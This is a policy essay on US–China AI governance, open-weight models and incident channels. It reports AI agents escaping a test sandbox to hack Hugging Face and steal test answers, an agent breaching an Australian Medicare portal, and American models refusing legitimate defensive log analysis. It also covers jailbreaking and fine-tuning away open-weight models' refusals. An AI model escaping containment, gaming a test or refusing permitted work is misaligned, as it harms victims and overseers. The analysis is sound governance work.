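Kazakhstan shows that a country can join both camps without giving up much. It joined Pax Silica in late June (Kemelova, 2026, *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy*). Three weeks later its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO treaty, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Mail.ru reported that the Kazakh government said it joined WAICO to gain access to other countries' experience and narrow the technology gap, reasons it could also have given for joining Pax Silica.

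| Country | In WAICO? | American-led groups and documents |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Pax Silica Declaration |
| Kenya | Yes | Network of testing institutes |
| Indonesia | Yes | No Pax Silica; separate arrangements with American organisations |
| Singapore | No | Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations; testing network |
| India | No | Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations; AI Opportunity statement |
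| United Arab Emirates | No | Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations; AI Opportunity statement |
| Bahrain | No | AI Opportunity statement only, as of June |

Indonesia has nickel and silica sand, which chipmakers' suppliers need, so it can sell to American buyers without joining a US-led group. Kenya helped found both WAICO and the network of testing institutes, and could in principle tell each what the other is doing. Singapore has tested models with a Beijing institute and brings Chinese and American scientists together to agree on research priorities, even though its formal ties look firmly American.

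Countries seem to choose mainly by what they lack. The Gulf states have money and energy but need advanced chips, which for now means American ones. The UAE joined Pax Silica early enough to influence its rules. Countries that can't afford large data centres get more from training places and free models. India is harder to explain this way. It would benefit from both offers but has joined only the American one, probably because of its rivalry with China.

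Joining WAICO or Pax Silica does not bind a country tightly to either group. A WAICO member can withdraw with a year's notice, and withdrawing from Pax Silica's declarations is no harder. Neither group is known to forbid its members from joining the other.

### Are there two blocs?

"Two blocs" describes the supply chains fairly well but the rules poorly. Pax Silica exists largely to reduce dependence on China, and American chip controls give countries a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington. A data centre in Malaysia must follow American licence rules to get Nvidia chips, even though Malaysia belongs to WAICO.

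Rules differ within each side as well as between them. California and the EU both require companies to publish or file accounts of severe risks and to report accidents, which puts California closer to the EU than to the US federal government's position. Like the EU, China regulates AI before release, but it tests for different things. WAICO has not yet written any rules for its members, and Brazil, Iran and Vietnam seem unlikely to adopt identical ones soon.

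This could change fairly quickly if either side made membership exclusive. Washington could refuse chip licences to countries in WAICO, or Beijing could reserve its best models for members. Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Malaysia would then have to choose between the two sides. Both governments have the means to force that choice. The American rule of November already requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia and Malaysia, and China's draft export controls would give WAICO members easier access to Chinese technology.

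## Can separate rules contain models that anyone can download?

Separate rules can contain downloadable models only for a while. A government can stop companies at home from publishing a model's weights, and it can stop its own agencies from using a foreign model. But nobody can get the weights back once people have downloaded them. If Washington keeps a dangerous American model behind safeguards, that works only until a developer in China or elsewhere publishes one that is about as capable.

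### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can look for signs of an attack, ban an account or withdraw the model. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer receives no data about how they use it. If Moonshot discovered a serious danger in Kimi K3, it could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to switch to it.

Users can also change the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for tying openness to demonstrated safety, warns that people can get around a published model's safeguards by training it further. Zhipu admitted in August that it would be unable to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

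The law does little to contain a model once its weights are published. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, note that even President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect, covered only closed weights. Beijing has more power over open models because so many of their leading developers are Chinese. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that Beijing could stop these developers from releasing weights. But like any other government, it would have to act before the release.

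Hardware is still the main practical limit on who can run a downloadable model, and Webster says it can cost millions of dollars for the most capable ones. Most people therefore use a model like K3 through a hosting company, which must obey local law and can cut off a suspicious customer. A government or criminal group with its own chips can run the model without that oversight.

### Refusals and missing knowledge

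A developer can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns how to help with them.

People can remove an open-weight model's safeguards quickly and easily, according to research from May cited in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). An attacker might not even need to retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro, since FAR.AI's testers got past its refusals with a few lines of text.

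Keeping the material out of training should give longer-lasting protection, as the Singapore Consensus concluded. But it probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out the specialised knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, while hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

GLM-5.3 shows how much ability a model can gain after its base is trained. According to Zhipu's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from further training. It scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws, and Zhipu said its cyber ability had grown faster than expected. Some of this growth was deliberate, as Zhipu had trained the model on hacking tasks. A company with similar resources could presumably do the same to a filtered model, but a small criminal group might not be able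 to afford it.

Researchers are also trying to erase knowledge from finished models, or to build models that resist tampering. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports criticism that these methods either damage useful abilities or are too easy to defeat, but says it is far too early to dismiss them. A good test of these safeguards would measure how much computing power and expertise an attacker needs to restore the missing ability. Developers would have to run that test before releasing a model, because they can't fix a weak safeguard in copies people have already downloaded.

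### Why Chinese companies give models away

Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) points out that publishing weights makes it harder for a company to recover the cost of training. Many Chinese developers do it anyway, partly because they can't serve all their customers themselves. Scientific American reported that when Moonshot had to turn away subscribers in July, it was about to publish weights that other companies could host. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States.

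Openness also helps Chinese companies win foreign users. Li Zixuan of Zhipu told an interviewer that Americans "just don't accept your API", meaning they won't send their data to a Chinese company's servers. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 persuaded the company to publish. Webster adds that the attention from publishing can attract investors and skilled staff.

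The companies can still make money. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Moonshot requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with it, and that its revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since K3's release. Alibaba uses its free Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud service. It also has enough computers to serve many customers itself, which may be why it sometimes keeps its best model closed. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed too.

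The Chinese government gains influence when other countries adopt Chinese models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects those countries to accept Chinese technical standards and governance norms too, which he calls "using technology to carry rules".

### How widely people use them

Nobody has a complete count of downloaded models in use, because people can run them without telling anyone. The best figures come from Hugging Face, where developers publish models and others post modified versions, known as derivatives.

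| Period | Measure on Hugging Face | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | Share of all downloads | 17.1%, against 15.8% for American models |
| September 2025 | Share of new derivatives | 63% |
| Autumn 2026 | Share of derivatives | About 70% |

The first two rows come from *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), and the last comes from the Trivium China Podcast. The derivative figures, though more impressive than the download figures, measure what developers build on, and many derivatives may have hardly any users. A single download can also serve millions of people if a company puts the model in a popular product.

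Some users of Chinese open models are in countries with close ties to the United States. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which had some government funding and was Japan's largest model when it came out in March, is built on DeepSeek V3. People discovered this by inspecting its configuration files. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen. A government that wants to keep out Chinese models therefore has to check whether Japanese and Singaporean models are built on them.

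### What Beijing might restrict

In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). But he also called for better safeguards against loss of control. Webster thinks the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

Chinese scholars have proposed several ways to do it. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers:

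| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Filing with a regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment |
| Core technology affecting national security | No open release in principle, or a limited one under strict control |

The effect of separate rules would depend a lot on which models regulators chose to cover, and parameter count alone would be a poor way to decide. Zhipu says its GLM-5.4, released in late November with 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion.

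Huang Li, another scholar, would bar developers from publishing any model that could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems. That would rule out most of the best open models, since finding flaws is now an ordinary part of coding. Zhipu says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws.

China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that the country's standards body has begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. Colville says it is still unclear whether the automatic licences in the ministry's draft export controls would mean extra paperwork or real control.

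Companies can also choose to delay releasing a model's weights. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it strengthened safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Two weeks is long enough to fix some of the flaws the partners find, but too short to prepare hospitals and power companies for much stronger attackers.

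Outside analysts disagree about what will happen to China's open models. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported warnings that a change in regulation could be imminent, and Uren suspected that the flood of powerful open models was ending. Cheung and Wang expect tiered rules rather than a ban. A Zhipu engineer told them that publishing models changes little for China's security, because most people can't run the biggest models on a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones. That argument overlooks criminals who can rent the computers needed to run these models.

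Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the authorities already monitor the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks a serious cyber threat or a demonstration of AI-assisted bioweapons work is more likely to trigger one. Chinese officials may also expect American laboratories to encounter new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block the next release. But this works only if the danger appears before a Chinese developer publishes a model with the same danger.

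Events since the summer fit Webster's account better than Uren's. Moonshot published K3 a day early and K3.1 Pro in November, and the draft export controls leave room for open releases. A major accident could still change this quickly.

### What Washington has restricted

American restrictions have mostly covered what the government itself uses. In December 2025, the annual defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the policy to civilian agencies in an order signed on 24 July 2026 and made public in October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

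The civilian order also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek, so an agency that bought a product based on Rakuten AI 3.0 would probably break the order, perhaps without knowing.

Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, which stores data in China. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate* that what matters is who owns and operates the server. An agency could run the weights on its own computers and send nothing to China. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or security flaws, but the evidence it cited was about DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Zhang's *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory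 and said it ignored the two presidents' consensus.

Wider restrictions have made less progress. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the White House held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After K3 came out, officials considered declaring a national emergency to restrict dealings in Chinese models and making American companies liable for hosting them. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October officials had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

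American companies are divided over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. In a letter, 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google and Amazon, urged the government not to. Anthropic didn't sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). The article prefers another of Anthropic's proposals, safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Chinese models could be sold in the United States only if they passed.

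This is fairer than a ban by nationality and would make American hosting companies safer. But a hacker in a third country could download a model that had failed. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be legal in the United States.

### What defenders would lose

Hugging Face's experience in July is the best argument against a broad American ban. Its staff needed a model that would process real attack commands to investigate the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. The safeguards on leading American models blocked this work because the models couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, running on its own hardware, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company said this took hours instead of the usual days, and its sensitive data never left its systems.

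American developers could reduce the need for Chinese models by giving verified defenders access to less restricted versions of their models. But a small company under attack may not have time to apply, and a model it has already downloaded will work even if the developer's service is down.

Attackers get the same convenience. In August the security firm Dream found that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios.

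### How long a national rule can hold

Rules are easiest to enforce when they govern something people do in public, as China's content rules do. A Chinese citizen may be able to run a foreign model that gives uncensored answers about Tiananmen, but needs a platform to spread them, and the government controls the platforms. A hacker can use a model in private, so a rule meant to keep dangerous skills from private individuals fails once anyone publishes a capable enough model.

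In practice, American safeguards on a new hacking skill work only until open-weight models with comparable skill appear, which takes four to seven months by UK AISI's July estimate. That gap may now be growing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports an insider's estimate that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027. At the company's usual pace, it would come out in January, about six months earlier. If every other open developer were equally late, the gap could reach 10 to 13 months.

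US curbs on overseas computing probably won't slow all Chinese developers equally. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo says that some depend less than Moonshot on chips abroad, and that DeepSeek and Zhipu are working with Huawei on alternatives. How soon anyone can download a capable model depends on which developer publishes one first, so slowing one company may achieve little.

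For the same reason, Beijing couldn't close the gap in the rules alone. If it stopped Chinese companies from publishing model weights, hackers would turn to the best open models from the United States and Europe, where Nvidia and the French company Mistral publish theirs. These might be less capable at first, so the ban would still give defenders some time. Chinese models that had already been downloaded would remain available, but they would improve only if somebody trained them further, and defenders could prepare for roughly what they can do.

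## What would separate regimes do to safety?

Separate AI regimes would probably do the most harm by keeping each side from learning about the other's accidents. Differences in testing rules matter less, and some duplicated testing would be useful. The effect on safety depends a lot on how the regimes separate, because two governments with very different laws can still agree on what to do about an escaped agent.

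### Five ways it could do harm

Developers might test less to keep up. If American rules required a month of testing before release and Chinese rules required none, every American model would reach customers a month later. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that American AI executives name Chinese competition as a key reason for their hurry, even while warning of a catastrophe.

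But the loss wouldn't grow with each release, because engineers can build the next model while testers examine the current one. A month of testing would cut a seven-month lead to six months, and later tests wouldn't shorten it further. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both announced slowdowns without any Chinese promise to match them. OpenAI's nearest competitors are also American, so a deal with Beijing would relieve only part of the competitive pressure. Rivalry with China may harm safety more through its effect on policy in Washington than through its effect on the labs. Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the Trump administration cited the need to outpace China as a reason for very light regulation.

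Laboratories could also repeat accidents that the other side has already had. Warnings can be slow even between allies. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the last month of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

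Separate regimes can't explain that delay, and they don't stop all learning. Within two months, TC260's drafters had learned the main lesson of the Hugging Face attack from public reports. A split would do the most damage where companies publish nothing, such as on near misses that alarm engineers but harm no one.

The greatest danger is that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. An AI agent that breaks into a network uses much the same techniques as a spy, and state hackers now use AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* covers reports that Iranian and Chinese hackers have used AI to scale up attacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and Britain. Officials who found an AI agent in a power grid would reasonably suspect a foreign government first.

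Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warned in September that officials might have only minutes to decide how to respond if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Automated defences could shorten that time further. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes the sequence they fear, in which one country's defensive AI reacts to suspicious activity and the other treats the reaction as a deliberate attack.

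A more ordinary AI mistake came close to causing an armed confrontation. In spring 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write an intelligence report, which wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a closer review caught the error, according to a CNN investigation retold in Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. No AI had escaped, and a hotline to Beijing might not have helped, since the false report was circulating inside the American military.

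However, governments usually respond to hacking slowly and without weapons. Australia's prime minister complained to Altman and set up a taskforce. Beijing would have less reason than Australia to accept an apology from an American company, though more if relations were good at the time. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry mainly about AI speeding up a crisis and flooding leaders with information. Outside a crisis, an intrusion would probably end in diplomatic protests, but during a standoff over Taiwan the consequences could be much worse, particularly as the 2022 American nuclear policy, cited by Al-Sayed, left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks.

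Developers might also move to the country with the weaker rules, or do their riskiest work there. No leading developer is known to have done so to escape AI safety rules. Chip controls and investment reviews make it hard to move between the United States and China, so hostile separation would partly prevent this problem. A third country with cheap power, American chips and no AI law is a more plausible destination. European and Californian rules would still apply if the developer sold its models in those places. However, many rules don't apply until a developer releases something, and both the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins happened during internal tests.

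Finally, if the two governments didn't accept each other's test results, each would test every important model itself. *Red Lines*, a report with recommendations for US agencies, proposes that the Commerce Department assess each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. If Beijing did the same with American models, the few people who can run these tests would rush to repeat each other's work.

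Duplicated work is probably the easiest drawback of separate regimes to accept. A second laboratory can catch what the first one missed, and when laboratories with little reason to flatter each other reach similar findings, as Anthropic and Shanghai AI Lab did, their agreement is good evidence. The duplication is wasteful when the two laboratories use different methods and nobody can tell why their scores differ.

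### What separation could improve

Under a single global rulebook, countries would have to agree on what a chatbot may tell people about Tiananmen Square. Separate rules avoid that argument and let each society make its own decisions about privacy, job losses and children's use of AI. This helps with harms that stay inside a country, but not with a pathogen or a self-copying agent, which could cross borders.

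Separate regimes can also try different approaches at the same time. Moonshot removed hacking material from a model's training data, while American companies mostly offer dangerous skills only through a monitored service. The regimes also set different deadlines for reporting incidents. In a few years it should be possible to see whether the shorter deadlines produced useful warnings or just incomplete reports. Such comparisons can be made only if somebody publishes the results.

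When regulators are independent, one can protect people from another's mistakes. The best example is from aviation. American regulators had certified the Boeing 737 MAX and at first let it keep flying after its second fatal crash, on 10 March 2019. China grounded it the next day, and the United States followed on 13 March. The drawback of this independence was that Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the aircraft until more than two years after American regulators had cleared it, and many people suspected that trade tensions were part of the reason.

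The Hugging Face attack is a similar example from AI. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese model helped with the defence. If every available model had had the same safeguards, they might all have refused to help. But the two countries' models are not fully independent. Chinese developers who train on American models' outputs may also copy those models' flaws, so a trick that works on Claude could also work on a model distilled from it.

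Separate regimes can act while a global treaty is stalled. On 21 September 2026, Australia and 21 other countries called for global oversight of AI development, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Trump rejected the idea the next day. California, the EU and China already had rules in force, and none had waited for the others. The objection is that companies and officials get used to their own regime's forms and thresholds, which makes a common rule harder to introduce later. That seems a fairly small drawback compared with the benefit of having rules several years earlier.

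### Three forms a divided system could take

| | Hostile separation | Separate rules with a common floor | Convergence through markets and standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | Sells in one market and avoids contact with the other side's testers | Follows two rulebooks but fills in one incident form | Builds to the strictest large market and sells the same product elsewhere |
| A regulator | Learns about foreign accidents from the news or from spies | Has a named contact abroad, and a duty to answer | Accepts a test that companies already use |
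| A third country | Has to pick a supplier, and gets that supplier's rules too | Can buy from both and report accidents to both | Adopts an existing standard instead of writing its own |
| Signs in 2026 | Chip licences, the order against DeepSeek, China's draft export bans | The Lima statement, the agreed incident channel | Overlapping Californian and European duties, Chinese models on American clouds |

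In hostile separation, both governments put their effort into controlling who may have AI. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says both already do this, and that few of their measures would help if a model escaped. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face ran on American chips in an American data centre, so no ban on Chinese technology would have stopped them.

Rhetoric can be much more hostile than policy. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* attacked a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that discussed such strikes as a way to stop China from building general AI first. The report's lead author conceded that strikes could lead to military escalation. Such strikes are not American policy, but a government that takes the threat seriously has a reason to hide its data centres, which inspectors would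 need to find under any future limit on training.

A common floor would leave most laws unchanged. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren propose a standing dialogue to write shared definitions, exchange routine information, set up incident notifications, and review each incident afterwards. They model it on the two militaries' regular talks about encounters at sea. The review would be particularly useful because officials could find out why a warning had arrived late and fix the cause before the next incident. The definitions could build on the incident response section of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, to which scientists from both countries contributed.

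Belfield designed a stronger version in 2024. Countries would keep their own AI laws, an international agency would check that each law met a minimum standard, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. It would also discourage developers from moving to a country without rules, because they couldn't get the chips there. The plan would probably still work on Indonesia or Kazakhstan, but it would work less well on China, which is moving to its own chips.

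Under convergence, no government has to negotiate. California and the EU already expect similar safety documents, so a Chinese company that wants European customers has a reason to write one. But markets reward only what customers or large regulators ask for, and a developer that gives its weights away or sells mainly in China may never come under that pressure. Companies could also converge on a weak standard because it is cheap to meet.

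All three forms exist at once in December 2026. Chip policy is close to hostile separation. The incident channel would be a common floor if it worked. The clearest convergence is between California and Europe, with China mostly outside it.

### An American agent in a Chinese power grid

The break-in at Hugging Face is a realistic starting point. Chatham House describes how OpenAI's models, while taking a test in a sealed environment, found an unknown flaw in another company's software and got out. They moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with an internet connection, broke into Hugging Face's servers and stole the answers to the test. The intrusion reportedly went unnoticed for about a week, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous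 agent had broken in. OpenAI took responsibility less than a week later, as Elmira recounts in *When AI Escapes*.

In November, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that agents could get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way. Suppose agents from an American laboratory, while answering test questions about electricity prices, break into a Chinese grid operator's network, copy some files and leave a small test file on a server, as the agent in Australia did. The power stays on. Chinese engineers notice the intrusion before the laboratory knows about it.

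| Hours | No channel | Bare hotline | Agreed definitions and shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | The operator cuts off the affected systems and alerts Chinese regulators, who see that the traffic came from American servers | The same, while officials argue about whether this is serious enough for a call | The break-in meets the agreed threshold, so Beijing sends the times and internet addresses |
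| 6–24 | The security ministry takes over and suspects American intelligence | Beijing calls, and the duty officer in Washington has heard nothing | Washington tells every large laboratory to search its records for those addresses |
| 24–48 | Diplomats ask questions through the embassy, and Chinese hackers prepare a response | American spy agencies say it wasn't them, and nobody has asked the right laboratory | The laboratory finds the test, stops it and hands over its records |
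| 48–72 | Beijing accuses Washington in public, or retaliates quietly | Washington says it was probably an accident but can't prove it | Engineers on both sides compare records and look for other systems the agents entered |

Existing communication lines would be little help in the first column. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh point out in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the defence ministries' telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call. That would use up two of the three days before anyone spoke.

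A hotline alone does only slightly better, because a denial contains little information. Suppose Chinese officials start out 80% sure that American intelligence is responsible. An American official calls to say it was an accident. A guilty government would say the same nine times out of ten, so the Chinese officials should still be about 78% sure. If the laboratory then supplies details that would turn up ten times as often in a real accident as in a cover story, the figure falls to about 26%. These numbers are made up, but with any similar ones the evidence lowers suspicion far more than the call.

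Good evidence would include the task the laboratory had set and a list of every other system the agents had tried to enter. Agents looking for test answers would probably have tried many unrelated websites, while a spy would concentrate on the grid and try to keep access to it. Chinese engineers could also withhold part of their own logs and check whether the American records contained the withheld commands. A match would be strong evidence that the records came from the real intruders, but it wouldn't rule out that someone in Washington had asked the laboratory to carry out the intrusion. An intelligence agency could also use the channel to pass off a failed operation as an accident, and one such case would be enough to make Beijing doubt every later warning.

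It is hard to define what counts as an incident. Elmgren and Koh suggest an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent large-scale response. A quiet break-in with no power cut might not qualify, even though Beijing could misread it. They also want to keep questions about who was responsible out of the channel, but in this case that is mainly what Beijing needs to know. A better threshold would cover any unauthorised entry into a listed type of infrastructure, even if nothing broke. The system proposed in New York in September could include telling the other side about acts that it might misread as an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

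The best column also assumes a faster response than any government has yet managed. OpenAI's email about Medicare reached a public inbox at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, and staff took almost 36 hours to open it. By the end of the first 72 hours they had started sorting through the report but hadn't begun to check whether the flaw was real, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after the email, according to Information Age. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's own systems had also missed the intrusion. In the Chinese case, the response might not begin until months after the break-in.

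American law would have to change too. Washington can answer Beijing within a day only if laboratories keep good records and have to search them when the government asks. Al-Sayed calls a channel pointless without state regulation of the companies, which slightly overstates the case because a company in serious trouble might well cooperate without being required to. But a voluntary system would be weakest when the company most wanted to protect itself from a lawsuit.

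### Nuclear weapons, aircraft and telephones

The United States and the Soviet Union had rival laws, alliances and arsenals, and still agreed on procedures for accidents. They used their crisis hotline dozens of times, and in 1983 the American defence secretary called it "invaluable in major crises", according to War on the Rocks. In 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A year later they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which CNAS (2021) describes as a way to avoid miscalculation. From 1987 they added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which today work around the clock and send arms control messages in standard formats.

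The AI channel is the same kind of arrangement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls it a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals understand each other without limiting what they build. The record is encouraging but hard to measure because, according to Lawfare, most crisis messages are classified and nobody can know what would have happened without the hotline.

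As Al-Sayed argues, the nuclear comparison fails because of who owns the technology. Governments held their own nuclear weapons, so an official sending a warning worked for the organisation that knew the facts. With AI, a private company knows them first. Existing rules can also fail to cover new kinds of machines. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel in front of an American Predator drone over the Black Sea and then struck it. Shugart (2024) says in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the fighter's behaviour would have broken the Incidents at Sea rules if the drone had carried a crew.

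A good warning can also fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the operators. People had time to work out that the rocket was harmless. Foreign Policy's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) credits human judgement with stopping some of the Cold War's worst false alarms, and notes that some shipboard defence systems can act without a human decision.

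Civil aviation is a better model for handling evidence. The Soviet Union stayed out of the International Civil Aviation Organization until 1970, yet direct flights between Moscow and New York began in 1968 under a separate agreement. Each country certified its own aircraft, and the two shared only what the route needed. When an airliner crashes, international rules let the country that built it join the investigation. After a Boeing 737 crash killed 132 people in southern China in March 2022, American specialists helped Chinese investigators recover data from the plane's recorders. An AI agreement could give the laboratory and the victim similar rights to join an investigation.

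Even aviation has limits, since China had published no final report on that crash three years later. More importantly, nobody can hide a crashed airliner, while a laboratory may be the only one to know that its AI agent escaped. Aircraft also change slowly, so regulators can spend years on a new design and then rely on the result, but an AI developer may update a model several times before a foreign regulator has finished testing the first version. And an airline has to satisfy American officials before it can fly to New York, whereas people there can download a foreign model without official approval.

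Telephone standards are the best case for convergence. In the 1990s, mobile phones built for one of the two main digital standards usually didn't work on the other's networks, but their owners could still call each other because the networks had a common floor of numbering and connection rules. China introduced its own third-generation standard in 2009. By the fourth generation, manufacturers wanted one large market for their equipment, and most of the industry had settled on a single family of standards.

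The split over Huawei did not undo this. After the United States blacklisted the company in 2019, some American engineers held back from standards meetings because they weren't sure what they could legally say there. A year later the Commerce Department changed its rules so that they could take part. A similar exemption for AI safety tests and incident reports would require little of the United States and wouldn't send China any chips.

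Security standards met more resistance. In 2003 China tried to make its own encryption standard compulsory for wireless networks, and foreign manufacturers would have had to work with selected Chinese companies to use it. The US government treated this as a trade barrier, and China suspended the plan in 2004. A compulsory Chinese test for AI agents could raise the same suspicion, even if it was good.

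Market pressure is also weaker for AI safety than it was for telephones. A customer in Jakarta who buys a phone built to the wrong standard finds out immediately, because it has no signal. If she buys an AI agent whose developer skipped the tests for deception, it will probably work well for her, and the people it eventually harms may be in another country.
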